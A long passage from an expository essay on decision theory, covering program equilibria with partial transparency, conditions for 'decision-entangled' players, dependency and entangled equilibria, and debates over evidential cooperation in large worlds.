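In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues returned to partial inspection, using programs instead of networks. Each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. *Transparency* is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. A program's *caution* is the minimum probability it must assign to opponents it would cooperate with before it cooperates. The payoffs are each 1 point lower than those used here.

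The simulations followed populations of eight kinds of program, in which the kinds that earned more became more common. In one series, the information programs had about each other depended on how differently they behaved. With caution at 0.8 and transparency at 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. When transparency rose to 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, transparency of 0.14 was enough, but with caution at 1, the programs needed to identify each other completely.

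The jump may be sharp partly because there were only eight programs. The results also depend on the assumption that the finite FairBot fails to find certain proofs, whose length is an open question. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed that it does find them, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that language models can also write programs that read their opponents' code and adapt to it, and that populations of these models settle into approximate program equilibria.

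Duclaux and colleagues also prove that letting programs inspect each other leaves the pure equilibrium outcomes of the original game unchanged if both players have *undetectable deviations*. A player has these if she can always replace her program with one that does what she likes and that her opponent can't distinguish from the original. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then defect, because a player who swaps a cooperating program for an indistinguishable defecting one keeps her opponent's cooperation and gains a point.

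### What distant agents lack

Two distant agents with no contact always have undetectable deviations, because neither receives any information about the other's program. A defender of acausal cooperation can't cite FairBot in reply. Fair 2 responds to Fair 1 because it has Fair 1's code, and if a programmer replaced Fair 1 with a defector, Fair 2 would receive different code and defect.

In Kollin's terms, each FairBot is to the other as a predictor is to an agent, so there is an arrow in both directions. A logi-causalist can therefore cooperate with an opponent whose code is nothing like hers, as long as her algorithm's output helps determine what the opponent's search finds. FairBot is a counterexample to the idea that logical dependence requires identical programs, but it doesn't give Kollin's players the dependence they lack.

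The success of these programs doesn't favour either side in the dispute about acausal influence. To check whether a pair of programs is in equilibrium, we hold the opponent's program fixed while a player considers changing hers, and the opponent's *act* changes only because his program reads her new code. So a causal theorist who had to submit a program would have good reason to choose FairBot or PrudentBot. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues say they analyse the game from the policy designers' standpoint partly to avoid the philosophical problems that arise from the agent's own.

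Those problems return if we imagine FairBot as an agent deciding what to do. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. But the proof screens off the correlation between their acts, so an ordinary evidentialist who had found it would defect. FairBot cooperates only because it follows its rule regardless, and in this respect it resembles an updateless agent. If it reconsidered after finding the proof, its opponent would face a different program, and there might be no proof to find.

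The theorem about undetectable deviations also holds the other player's program fixed, so it doesn't settle whether distant agents should cooperate. An evidentialist can accept the theorem and still cooperate with a distant near-copy. If she decided to swap in a defecting program, that would be evidence that the near-copy had done the same, even though it could never detect her swap.

Distant agents are a harder case for a logi-causalist. They can still reason about each other, and each may have a detailed model of how the other thinks. But if one of them decides differently, nothing updates the other's model of her the way a program game gives Fair 2 new code. His model would have to depend on her algorithm for some other reason, for example because he worked out from general principles what an agent like her would do. He could then be right about her for the same reason that two approximators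 of one theory usually agree, and on Kollin's graph that kind of agreement gives her no influence over him.

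## Two players who must judge how similar they are

A player who can't inspect her opponent has to estimate how closely his choice is tied to hers. For an evidentialist, this estimate is the evidential gap g. The examples so far stipulated g or the probabilities behind it, but real players have to work it out. A logi-causalist can therefore doubt that evidentialism handles near-copies any better than logi-causalism does. Perhaps the evidentialist's correlations seem to hold despite small differences between two agents only because nobody has said exactly what the correlations are.

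### What has to match

Jim Buhler tried to list what two players of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma must have in common. He calls two players *decision-entangled*, or linked for short, when their choices in the problem they face depend on each other. Two imperfect copies can be linked in the dilemma even if they would choose differently in other problems. This standard is looser than Kollin's, under which any difference between the two agents' tables separates them.

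Buhler introduces his conditions through pairs of players. The players first need compatible decision theories, and a player called Hilary fails this condition because her theory doesn't match her opponent's. Two theories can be compatible without being identical, for example if both tell a player to take the link between the players' choices into account. But if a causal theorist and an evidentialist are assured that their choices are linked, the causal theorist ignores this and defects while the evidentialist cooperates, so the assurance was false.

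John and Arif both follow EDT, but John believes that they are linked and Arif doesn't, so John cooperates and Arif defects. Since they share a decision theory, Buhler traces the difference to how they formed their beliefs. To be linked, two players need linked ways of forming beliefs: they reach similar conclusions from similar evidence, and neither can change his way of forming beliefs on his own. They also need to have seen compatible evidence.

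The last condition is that a player accepts the link as a reason for choosing. David, a causal theorist, plays against a perfect copy of himself. Whatever David does, the copy does too, so Buhler counts them as linked, but David doesn't see this as a reason to cooperate, and he defects. A commenter objected that two causal theorists aren't linked and both just happen to defect. Buhler agreed about two causal theorists picked at random, whose matching choices are a coincidence, but not about copies.

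These conditions also apply to what each player thinks about the other. If Alice thinks Bob doubts the link, she should expect him to defect. She therefore needs to believe that he shares her view, that he believes she shares his, and so on. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and two strangers have no obvious way to get it.

### How sure Alice must be

In an *Appendix* to his conditions, Buhler calculates how confident Alice must be. Let k be her credence that she and Bob are linked, and q the chance that Bob cooperates if they aren't. If she cooperates, a linked Bob cooperates as well, and if she defects, he defects. So

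P(C | C) = k + (1 − k)q

P(C | D) = (1 − k)q

The difference between the two is k, so Alice's evidential gap equals her credence in the link. With the standard payoffs, she should cooperate when that credence exceeds 1/3. Buhler treats the link as either complete or absent, but he notes that being 40% sure of a complete link is mathematically the same as believing in a partial one.

The chance q doesn't affect the answer in this game. If the players are linked, Alice is choosing between 3 points and 1, so cooperating gains her 2. If they aren't, defecting gains her 1 point whether Bob cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). She therefore only needs to compare 2k with 1 − k.

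Now suppose a lone defector gets 5. Defecting against an unlinked cooperator gains 2 points, while defecting against an unlinked defector still gains only 1. On average it gains 1 + q, so Alice should cooperate when 2k is greater than (1 − k)(1 + q), or

k > (q + 1) / (q + 3)

The threshold is 1/3 if an unlinked Bob always defects and 1/2 if he always cooperates. Johannes Treutlein suggested to Buhler that the two games differ because only the first has additive payoffs, and Buhler gives an informal proof that q doesn't affect the threshold in any Prisoner's Dilemma with additive payoffs. He leaves open how Alice should estimate q in the others. This is hard because an unlinked Bob may be making his decision about her in a way she can't reconstruct.

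Even the lower threshold is hard to meet when several conditions must all hold. Suppose Alice is 70% sure that she and Bob have compatible decision theories. Given that, she is 70% sure that they form beliefs in linked ways, and given both, 70% sure that they have seen compatible evidence. Her credence in the link is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, which is barely enough for her to cooperate in the first game. In the second game, it is enough only if she thinks Bob has less than about a 4% chance of cooperating if they aren't linked.

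### Whether matching beliefs are enough

A commenter on Buhler's proposal doubted that the way players form their beliefs matters. Suppose Alice and Bob have completely different methods and evidence but happen to arrive at the same beliefs, including the true belief that they have the same beliefs and decision procedure. The commenter thought that they should cooperate. In practice, two people may need similar methods and evidence to arrive at such beliefs, but once they have them, how they formed them is irrelevant to what they should do.

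Buhler replied with the example of an opponent who always cooperates. Alice may believe that she is linked with him and cooperate, and he will cooperate too. But he would still cooperate if she defected, so her belief is false and she gets one point less than she could have. Two players don't create a link by each believing in one. They may be what Buhler calls "two suckers cooperating for wrong reasons" when either could have exploited the other.

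The example isn't quite a counterexample, because a player who cooperates no matter what doesn't share Alice's decision procedure, whereas in the commenter's case Alice correctly believes that Bob does share it. Buhler's more general point still holds. If Alice became convinced that she ought to defect, nothing in the commenter's story implies that Bob, who reasons by another method from other evidence, would become convinced of it too. The commenter accepted the need for some assumption that Alice can't revise her beliefs and defect while Bob's choice stays the same. But he regarded this as an assumption about how the players decide, while Buhler regarded it as one about how they form beliefs.

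Much of this disagreement arises because the commenter and Buhler are answering different questions. The commenter is right about what Alice should do given her beliefs, since she has nothing else to go on. Buhler is asking whether those beliefs are correct, and he assumes that a fact about the world determines whether two players are linked. He calls this assumption realist and admits it is controversial, though he expects his conclusions to hold without it. For an evidentialist, the relevant belief is a pair of conditional probabilities, and it isn't obvious what would make those correct.

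### Predictions that nobody tests

In an example from Martín Soto, Alice and Bob are programs that can read each other's code, but they are about equally complex, so neither can work out what the other will do. Alice notices that Bob's program defects by default when it runs into an error, which makes his defection slightly more likely. She also notices that the two programs have a similar overall structure, or that the same training process produced them. She therefore gives more probability to the outcomes in which both act alike and less to the others, which is enough for an evidentialist to cooperate.

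But Alice can test at most one of her two conditional predictions. If she cooperates, she may find out how well she predicted Bob's response to cooperation. She can't observe what he would have done if she had defected, because both programs are fixed mathematical objects and hers doesn't output "defect". Soto compares this to asking whether Fermat's Last Theorem would be false if the second digit of π were a 9. We can use mathematics to calculate what would happen under different laws of physics, but here we are supposing that the mathematics itself is different.

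Alice's estimates therefore come from rules of thumb, which she keeps or drops depending on how well they predict the mathematical facts she can check. Soto thinks capable agents will come to agree about those facts, because those who are wrong will see their predictions fail and correct themselves. They may still disagree about options that nobody takes.

Observed games may do little to correct a wrong estimate of how similar the players are. Suppose two forecasters are each 99% sure that Alice will cooperate, and both think that Bob will cooperate with probability 0.9 if she does. If she defects, the first forecaster puts the probability that Bob cooperates at 0.1, and the second puts it at 0.9. Alice's evidential gap is therefore 0.8 on the first forecast and zero on the second. But their overall probabilities that Bob cooperates are 0.892 and 0.900, so it would take a very long series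 of games to show which forecaster predicts him better.

Soto describes how this could prevent cooperation. Alice considers making a commitment, hoping Bob will reciprocate. By her rules of thumb, a program like his would probably respond badly, so she doesn't commit. Bob, using different rules, had concluded that he would reciprocate, and is surprised that she holds back. They fail to cooperate, though neither has made a prediction that turned out false. The same thing could happen repeatedly.

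Talking may not help either. If Alice tells Bob "If you say coconut, I will cooperate", he learns for certain that her program produces that sentence in this situation. He still has to use his own rules to judge how the program behaves when he says "coconut" and when he doesn't. Soto adds that the proof-searching programs that cooperate in program games don't avoid this difficulty, because an agent considering becoming one must first estimate how others would respond.

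Agents could get more feedback by occasionally choosing at random. Soto mentions that this is the standard remedy for agents that learn in this way, but random choices lower an agent's payoff and can disrupt cooperation that was working. Agents with no contact face a further problem. If Alice defects because of a private coin toss, Bob's choice shows how he acts when her coin comes up a certain way, but she wanted to know how he acts when she defects for a reason.

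Soto is still mildly optimistic. He expects highly capable agents to converge on many of the same rules of thumb because those rules work. He estimates a 20% chance that superintelligent AI systems would fail to coordinate for this reason, assuming that coordination is all they want.

### Settling a disagreement about correlation

People who think about cooperating with distant agents already disagree in this way, and Soto has a proposal for them. Two evidentialists, A and B, must decide together whether to take an action with a small downside in the hope that a third agent, C, will do something they want. A thinks C will do it with probability 0.9 if A and B act and 0.3 if they don't. B puts these probabilities at 0.65 and 0.55.

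They could average their estimates of the gap, which are 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B. The plain average is 0.35, which is just enough to justify acting if the ratio of cost to benefit is 1/3. But if they give B's estimate 60% of the weight, the average is 0.30 and they shouldn't act. Their decision can depend on the weights, so they need a reason for choosing them.

Soto suggests that A and B compare the rules of thumb behind the numbers. They can't test their rules on C directly, and wouldn't want to, since learning what C does would end the correlation. But they can test them on many other questions with known answers and trust whichever set does better. A more thorough but much more demanding version would pool both sets in a single reasoner, who would learn from everything A and B have each observed. Each rule would then be judged against all the others, so it couldn't score highly merely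 because one player's other rules were worse.

This seems a sensible way to choose between a careful reasoner and a careless one. It helps less when both have excellent records but disagree about an option nobody will take. Soto accepts that he is relying on good rules to generalise to such cases. He also points out that a rule may have become good by incorporating the fact the agents need to remain uncertain about.

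### Whether logical dependence is easier to check

A logi-causalist doesn't let her choice depend on untested hunches about resemblance, so she might take all this as support for her view. But Soto notes that his argument also applies to logical counterfactuals. What she supposes about Bob's program depends on which other mathematical facts she holds fixed, and Soto sees no privileged way to choose them.

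The logi-causalist's answer is well supported when the other player is an exact copy. Anyone can compare the two programs and prove that their outputs match, and a reasoner who gave up that theorem while supposing a different output would be hard to understand. Evidentialists have the same theorem and reach the same verdict. With a near-copy, the logi-causalist says that the other's choice stays as it is. Her answer is definite because her graph has no arrow between the two programs, but nobody can observe the impossible situation in which that arrow would make a difference. *Operationalizing FDT* proposes that she infer the arrows from patterns of probabilistic independence among logical facts, but then her graph depends on the same kind of probabilities as the evidentialist's gap.

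The evidentialist can get evidence that fits her question better by looking at how other pairs of players have behaved. Suppose that 250 pairs who resembled each other about as much as she and Bob do have played the dilemma. Both players cooperated in 120 games, both defected in 70, and they chose differently in 60. Of the 300 players who cooperated, 240 (80%) had a partner who cooperated. Of the 200 who defected, 60 (30%) had a partner who cooperated. This suggests a gap of 0.5 between the two conditional probabilities. The record tests both probabilities because some players took each option.

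The record isn't decisive, because she has to judge that she is typical of the group, and she may know things about herself that set her apart. It also doesn't help a logi-causalist, because the figures would be the same whether one player's choice determined the other's or both had a common source. So where there are comparable cases to count, the evidentialist's correlations seem better supported than logical dependence between agents who aren't identical. Without such cases, both views rest on judgments that nobody can check.

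### When finding out breaks the link

A player who is unsure how similar she is to her opponent will want to find out. But if her opponent looks into it too, they may learn different things, and then they no longer have compatible evidence.

Suppose Alice and Bob are each 40% sure that they reason alike, which is enough for both to cooperate in the standard game. Each can take a private test of whether they do. Each test is right 80% of the time, and the two err independently. If Alice's result is "alike", her credence that they reason alike rises to about 0.73. Bob's choice is linked to hers only if he also got "alike", so her credence in the link is about 0.58, and she cooperates. If her result is "different", her credence in the link is about 0.03, and she defects.

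If they are alike, their test results will differ 32% of the time, and one will cooperate while the other defects. Another 4% of the time, both will get the wrong result and defect. Each gets 2.6 points on average, compared with 3 if neither had taken the test. If they are different, the test lets Alice defect 80% of the time against someone whose choice isn't tied to hers, which gains her 0.8 points.

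At 40%, the test is therefore worth taking, because 0.6 × 0.8 is more than 0.4 × 0.4. If she is more than two-thirds sure that they are alike, an evidentialist does better not to take the test, even if it is free. Her decision to take it is evidence that he takes his, and two players who both take the test are more likely to make different choices.

Soto describes a more extreme case with many agents. An agent faces Newcomb's problem and cares how her counterparts elsewhere do in it. Some counterparts share her aims, while others reason exactly as she does but have the opposite aims, so their gains are losses to her. At first nobody knows which kind is more common. The split is in fact 60 to 40, and everybody investigates and learns whether they are in the majority or the minority.

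A member of the minority would now like all the agents to take both boxes, since this would hurt more of her opponents than allies. When everyone had the same evidence, her taking both boxes would have been a sign that everyone would. But she and the majority have since learned different things, so her choice is evidence only about the rest of the minority, who share her aims. She takes one box, and so does everybody else. The minority would have preferred that nobody investigate, but once one of them began, that was already evidence that the others had too.

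Further thought can do the same damage without any new observation, since an agent who reasons long enough may work out what the other will do. A commenter on Soto's proposal suggested that, instead of relying on whatever correlation they find, two agents could make their choices depend on the result of a third computation and commit to following it before either knows the result. Each could then learn a great deal about the other without losing the connection, because the uncertainty that matters is about the third computation. Like a shared module called by two different programs, this works only for agents who won't overrule the result once they see it. Each agent also needs some reason to think that the other is following the same computation.

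### Equilibria for players with linked beliefs

So far the players' conditional probabilities have been an input to the calculation. Game theorists usually also want to know whether two players' beliefs and choices fit together. To check for a Nash equilibrium, they hold one player's strategy fixed while the other considers changing hers. Wolfgang Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) replaced this test with an evidential one. It starts from a single probability distribution over pairs of acts, which may be correlated in any way. The distribution is a *dependency equilibrium* if every act that a player performs with positive probability has the highest expected utility *conditional on her performing it*.

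In his Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The following distribution is one of his equilibria.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **Player defects** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

If a player cooperates, the other cooperates with probability 3/4, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. If she defects, the other cooperates with probability 1/4, so defecting has an expected payoff of 3 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 1.5. The two acts are equally good, so she may perform either. The evidential gap is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, which equals the ratio of cost to benefit in this game. The two must be equal because with any other gap, one act would be better and players would never choose the worse one in equilibrium.

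Mutual cooperation for certain is also a dependency equilibrium, but the definition needs some care here because defecting has probability zero. Spohn treats such cases as the limit of distributions in which every act has a positive probability. In this game, certain cooperation is an equilibrium if the rare player who defects should expect cooperation with a probability of at most 1/2, and certain defection is an equilibrium if the rare player who cooperates should expect the same. Which equilibrium two players reach can therefore depend on their beliefs about an act that neither performs, and Soto says nobody can test these beliefs.

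*Dependency Equilibria*, a later manuscript by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, extends the theory to any number of players. They prove that any outcome at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. They count it as a strength of the theory that individually rational players can always reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without hurting someone else. But the theory also allows very bad outcomes. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose "high", 1 each if both choose "low", and nothing if they choose differently. If each player is certain that the other will do the opposite of what she does, both expect nothing from either option, so neither has a reason to change. The theory specifies what players should do given their beliefs about how their choices are linked, but not which links they ought to believe in.

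Spohn knew that his idea looked like causal nonsense, since each player's act seems to depend on the other's. He replies that the correlation may come from a common cause. The two criminals in the original story have a long career together, and by the time the police separate them, their views of the situation may have shaped each other. This explains how the correlation can arise without a causal loop, but it is less clear why a player should rely on it, because the smoker's gene is also a common cause. Spohn thinks each player can decide whether the link holds. Players who keep it can justify cooperating, while those who drop it defect. A causal theorist will ask what a player loses by dropping it. Spohn and colleagues don't try to answer that, and say they needn't choose between causal and evidential theories.

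*Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, a sketch that grew out of a conversation with Sam Eisenstat, starts from small changes instead of whole acts. Each player cooperates with some probability and has a belief about how much the other's probability changes when she changes her own. An *entangled equilibrium* is a pair of probabilities from which neither player expects to gain by a small shift. With Spohn's payoffs, suppose each player thinks the other's probability changes by a fraction, 0.9, of any change in hers. If she raises hers by 0.01, she expects to lose 0.01 points from her own added cooperation and gain 2 × 0.009 = 0.018 from the other player's. She therefore keeps raising it, and the only equilibrium is full cooperation. The same holds for any fraction above 1/2.

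In a second example, the rate depends on how close the two players' probabilities of cooperating are. The first player takes it to be 1 minus the square of the distance between the probabilities, and the second takes it to be 1 minus the distance. They agree that identical players are fully linked but disagree about how fast the link weakens as the distance grows. *Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* gives three equilibria. In one, both players cooperate for certain. In another, the first player cooperates for certain and the second half the time, so the first gets 1 point on average and the second 2.5. In the third, the first player cooperates about 71% of the time and the second never does.

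The first player then averages about 0.29 points, although she could guarantee herself 1 by defecting. She doesn't defect because she estimates that any reduction in her probability of cooperating would also reduce the other player's, and that the two effects would cancel. But the other player's probability is already zero, so the definition lets her count on an impossible reduction. Spohn's equilibria exclude this, because both players' conditional probabilities come from one joint distribution, and in every such equilibrium each player expects at least as much as she could guarantee herself.

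## Agents with different values in a very large universe

An agent may not be able to tell how closely a particular stranger resembles her, but a large enough universe contains many agents she will never observe or affect, and some of them probably think about decisions much as she does. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) argues that such agents should promote each other's values, though none of them will ever find out whether the others did. This is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). This case has the largest practical stakes of all, because an altruist who accepts ECL may have reason to spend much of her effort on values she doesn't hold.

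### From a donation game to the universe

Oesterheld starts with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people each get a letter and must answer "C" or "D" without communicating. Answering "C" gives each of the other nineteen players $2, and answering "D" gives the player herself $5. Each player cares only about her own money, and the letter says that they all reason alike about odd problems like this one. Each player gets $5 if everybody answers "D" and $38 if everybody answers "C".

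Let g be the evidential gap between one player and each of the others. Answering "C" costs her $5 and raises her expected payoff from the others by $38 × g, so an evidentialist answers "C" if g is above about 0.13. With a million other players, a gap of three in a million would be enough.

Oesterheld thinks that altruists in a large universe are in a similar position. His argument runs as follows.

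1. The universe contains many agents so far apart that nothing one does can affect another.
2. Some of them reason about such problems much as the agent does, so her choice is evidence about theirs.
3. Some of these have different values from hers, and care about what happens everywhere, including where she lives.
4. She can sometimes do a lot for their values at little cost to her own, and they can sometimes do the same for hers.
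5. If she does so, this is evidence that they do too, and her values gain more than they lose.

Suppose someone cares only about reducing involuntary suffering, and little of it remains where she lives. She can reduce it further, which is worth 1 unit by her values, or she can create a happy society that produces art and science, which is worth 100 units to distant agents who care about such things. One of those agents may live in a world that already has plenty of art but also a great deal of suffering that would be easy to relieve. Both do much better by their own values if each works on what the other cares about.

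Agents can cooperate even if no two of them can help each other directly. For example, A may be able to help only B, B only C, and C only A. If all three reason alike, A's helping B is evidence that C helps A.

Oesterheld applies the argument to distant agents because people on Earth usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. In his example, a postal worker who has seen years of replies to Hofstadter's letters tells a player that eighteen of the other nineteen will almost certainly answer "D". This information screens off the correlation, so the player switches to "D". The other players hear similar predictions and do the same. An agent can't get this kind of information about a place from which no signal will ever reach her.

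### Agreeing on a compromise without talking

Each distant agent has to work out what cooperating would involve, because it isn't choosing between two labelled options. In Oesterheld's example game, three players own cake and can send each other any amount of it, but they can't communicate. The table shows what a cake of each flavour is worth to each player, with the value of each player's holdings in brackets. The last row is an addition to his example.

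| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strawberry / vanilla** | 1 / 2 | 4 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| **Starts with** | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla (3) | 3 vanilla (3) | 1 strawberry (1) |
| **Oesterheld's division** | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla (5) | 1 strawberry (4) | 2 vanilla (2) |
| **Another division** | 2 vanilla (4) | 2 strawberry (8) | 2 vanilla (2) |

Every player does better under either division than by keeping their own cake, but player 1 prefers Oesterheld's and player 2 prefers the other. If the players aim at different divisions, some may end up worse off than when they started.

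Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. He relies on John Harsanyi's theorem that if a compromise ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever everyone involved does, it is equivalent to maximising some weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Equal weights aren't necessarily fair, because multiplying all of player 2's utilities by 100 would describe the same preferences but give player 2 a hundred times the influence.

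An agent might prefer weights that favour her own values. Oesterheld replies that the same reasoning will lead others to favour theirs. In his example, a man called Dennis would like everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But a player called Dana has just as good a reason to exempt herself, so if Dennis adopts his rule, he should expect people who think like him to exempt themselves too.

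*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) treats ECL as a bargaining problem with incomplete information. The agents must choose one of many compromises that would benefit them all, while uncertain about each other's values and circumstances. *Asymmetric ECL* (Finnveden) looks for a joint policy that each agent expects to benefit from following. Each agent must therefore think that following her part makes the others more likely to follow theirs. An agent who thinks her choice is almost no evidence about what the others will do has no reason to take part, however fair the policy is.

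### Copies with nothing to trade

The twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma are exact copies, but each wants money for *herself*. Although we would describe their motives in the same words, neither twin benefits from the other's gain, so they face a real dilemma.

Suppose both twins will give their winnings to the same charity and care only about how much it receives. With the standard payoffs, the charity gets 6 points if both cooperate, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating adds 2 points whatever the other twin does, so even a causal decision theorist cooperates. Copies with the same impartial values agree about how good every outcome is, so they have nothing to trade.

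Oesterheld says much the same about near-copies who share most of their values. They may still need to coordinate. If two of them want somebody to prove the Riemann hypothesis and don't care about a second proof, they would do better if they didn't both work on it, but neither has to give anything up for the other.

Differences in values are a serious problem for a logi-causalist who counts only exact algorithm-sharing. If she is an impartial altruist, the distant agents whose acts depend on hers already want what she wants. The agents she could trade with have different values and therefore run different algorithms, so evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) gives her no reason to help them.

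A logi-causalist could cooperate with a near-copy because their algorithms might be identical. But if an agent's values are part of its algorithm, an agent with different values can't be running hers. Her credence that the algorithms match is therefore zero, and no benefit is large enough to make up for that.

### Separating the algorithm from the values

Oesterheld is sceptical that agents correlate only with close copies. He points out that a decision theory is compatible with a very large range of minds. Two followers of EDT can have any values at all and can assign probabilities in different ways. This suggests that they might share a procedure that takes their values as an input:

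choose(values, beliefs, situation) → act

Someone who wants less suffering and someone who wants more art could both run this procedure.

But a logi-causalist doesn't think that sharing a decision procedure is enough for one agent to influence another. If two calculators of the same design are working on different sums, imagining a different answer to one gives no reason to think the other's answer would change. FDT treats agents with different values the same way, because it gives each utility function a separate node.

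She needs a computation that has the same input in both agents. This might be the choice of a general rule, such as "whatever your values, help other cooperators' values when this helps them much more than it sets back your own". If a shared module selects the rule before it receives anyone's values, then both agents' acts depend on what it selects. Similarly, Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred (2024) suggest in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, that agents with very different options can all think of themselves as facing one abstract decision about whether to commit to acting cooperatively towards others who engage in ECL.

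The suggestion has some force, because the argument for such a rule has the same form for every agent: "my values do better if everyone who reasons like me follows this rule." But each agent still has to check whether this claim is true of her own values. It may be false if hardly anyone can promote them, or if she can achieve nearly everything she wants without help. If she would have rejected the rule had she found the claim false, then her values played a part in her accepting it, and other agents don't share those values.

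As with any partly shared reasoning, the module also has to be exactly the same in both agents and has to determine what both agents do. So a logi-causalist can use this escape only if some agents commit to cooperating before they consult their values, and nobody has shown that many do.

### Whether tiny correlations add up

The agents correlated with an evidentialist don't have to be exact copies of her, and Oesterheld thinks the correlations can be weak. Suppose 99.99% of agents are uncorrelated with her on whether to cooperate, because most have never thought about it. If a billion agents remain, and each of them is one percentage point more likely to cooperate given that she does, she can expect ten million more cooperators if she cooperates.

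People are often suspicious of arguments that multiply a tiny probability by a huge number. Oesterheld answers that this argument isn't a bet on a single unlikely prize. He imagines drawing from a box of a million balls, where each draw has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a blue ball. Anyone who keeps drawing is almost certain to get quite a few blue balls.

A reader of *ECL potential objections and FAQ* pointed out that the results of correlated agents' actions may not be independent. Agents who think alike tend to be biased in the same direction, and something difficult for one may be difficult for all. Likewise, if the agent is wrong to treat her choice as evidence about strangers, she is wrong about all billion of them.

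Oesterheld also considers whether her cooperation could make some agents less likely to cooperate. He doubts that this is common. If someone thinks that 0.1% of agents cooperate and then learns that a randomly chosen one does, she should presumably raise her estimate. Also, the average correlation in a large group can be only very slightly negative, whereas it can take any positive value up to 1. For example, if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing.

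It matters more whose choices are correlated with an altruist's. In Hofstadter's game, the other nineteen players all want something different from what a given player wants, so their cooperation can only benefit her. In a large universe, many of the agents who reason like an altruist also share her values. If she decides to help agents with different values, that is evidence that her allies will do the same, which would take their efforts as well as hers away from the values they share.

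The following example isn't from Oesterheld or his critics, and its figures are only illustrative. Two equally large groups have different impartial values, and each contains N agents. An agent who helps the other group gives up 1 unit by her own group's values and provides 3 units by the other group's. Let g(own) be the evidential gap between her and each other member of her group, and g(other) the gap between her and each member of the other group. If she helps, she should expect her values to

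- lose 1 + (N − 1) × g(own)
- gain 3 × N × g(other)

When N is large, her own sacrifice of 1 hardly affects the total, and helping pays if

3 × g(other) > g(own)

| g(other) | g(own) | Net effect per member of each group | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15 | work for her own values |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.75 − 0.60 = +0.15 | help the other group |

The number of agents cancels out, so a larger universe makes the decision more important but doesn't change which option is better. With a billion agents in each group, the agent's values lose 150 million units in the first case and gain 150 million in the second. Shrinking both gaps in proportion doesn't change which option is better either, provided that N is large enough. Many weak correlations can outweigh the agent's own sacrifice, but not the same number of stronger correlations with her allies.

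Oesterheld's sample calculation is more favourable to cooperation because it assumes that all cooperators' decisions are perfectly correlated. Both gaps are then 1, and an agent should help other values whenever she can do so more efficiently than she can help her own. He calls this assumption unrealistic and uses it for illustration.

Nguyen and Aldred let the two gaps differ. In their model, 10,000 agents share the agent's values and 990,000 don't. Each agent can take $1 for its own values or cooperate, which spreads $3 equally over the values of all million agents. The agent's choice raises the probability that another agent chooses the same way by 0.002 if they share values and by 0.001 if they don't. She can expect about $21 for her values if she takes the $1 and about $30 if she cooperates, so she should cooperate. If the first gap were more than about 0.003, she should take the $1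 instead. The first gap can again be up to about three times the second before cooperating stops being worthwhile, because cooperating triples the money.

A logi-causalist can use the same rule with credences in place of gaps. She asks how likely an agent in each group is to run the computation whose output she is choosing. If this computation includes her values, the probability is zero for the other group, so she works for her own values. If it is independent of values, it may be equally common in both groups, and then she should help whenever doing so would benefit the other group's values more than it would set back her own. So a logi-causalist who can separate her algorithm from her values has a stronger reason to help agents with different values than an evidentialist whose similarity to agents with her values extends to many other traits.

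### When correlation follows values

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks the ratio is probably unfavourable. He sketches a model of decision-making on which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He therefore doubts that ECL can guide the actions of humans and early AI systems, and probably of advanced superintelligences too. In the two-group example, a correlation just over three times as strong would be enough to support his conclusion.

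There are ordinary reasons to expect such a pattern. An agent deciding whether to help strangers considers what her own values would gain and lose. An ally weighs nearly the same considerations, while a stranger weighs different ones. The upbringing that gave two agents the same values may also have given them similar habits of thought.

Jim Buhler, who worked out the conditions under which Alice and Bob are linked, raised a related doubt in 2023. He fully accepted that people should engage in ECL in theory, but denied that it gives them a reason to change their priorities in practice. To have such a reason, Alice would need counterparts whose values differ from hers, and she would have to find out what those values are, how common each is, and what would promote them.

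Buhler thinks ECL fails at this last requirement. Even if Alice had a rough idea of what cooperators across the universe value, the ones linked to *her* might not be typical. Whatever makes two agents decide alike probably also affects what they value. He compares this to evolution, where two animals that look and behave alike usually inherited the resemblance from a common ancestor and only rarely evolved it separately. A stranger who is linked to Alice but has different values must have come to think like her in some unusual way, and she can't tell what values he acquired in the process.

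Buhler also thought such links are very fragile. Two versions of Alice might hear the same argument on different days, from people of different status, and come to different conclusions. So he concluded that she should assume by default that ECL changes nothing. If she tries to help her counterparts anyway, she is more likely to waste her effort than to gain from it. He later warned that this might no longer be his view.

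Cooperation can be a mistake when an agent doesn't know whom to help, even if the correlations are favourable. With gaps of 0.25 and 0.6, the agent in the two-group example should help. But if half of all help promotes nobody's values, help is worth only 1.5 units on average, so her expected gain per member is 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, against a loss of 0.6. She can't assume that the strangers will understand her values better than she understands theirs, because her difficulty in understanding them is evidence that they have similar difficulty.

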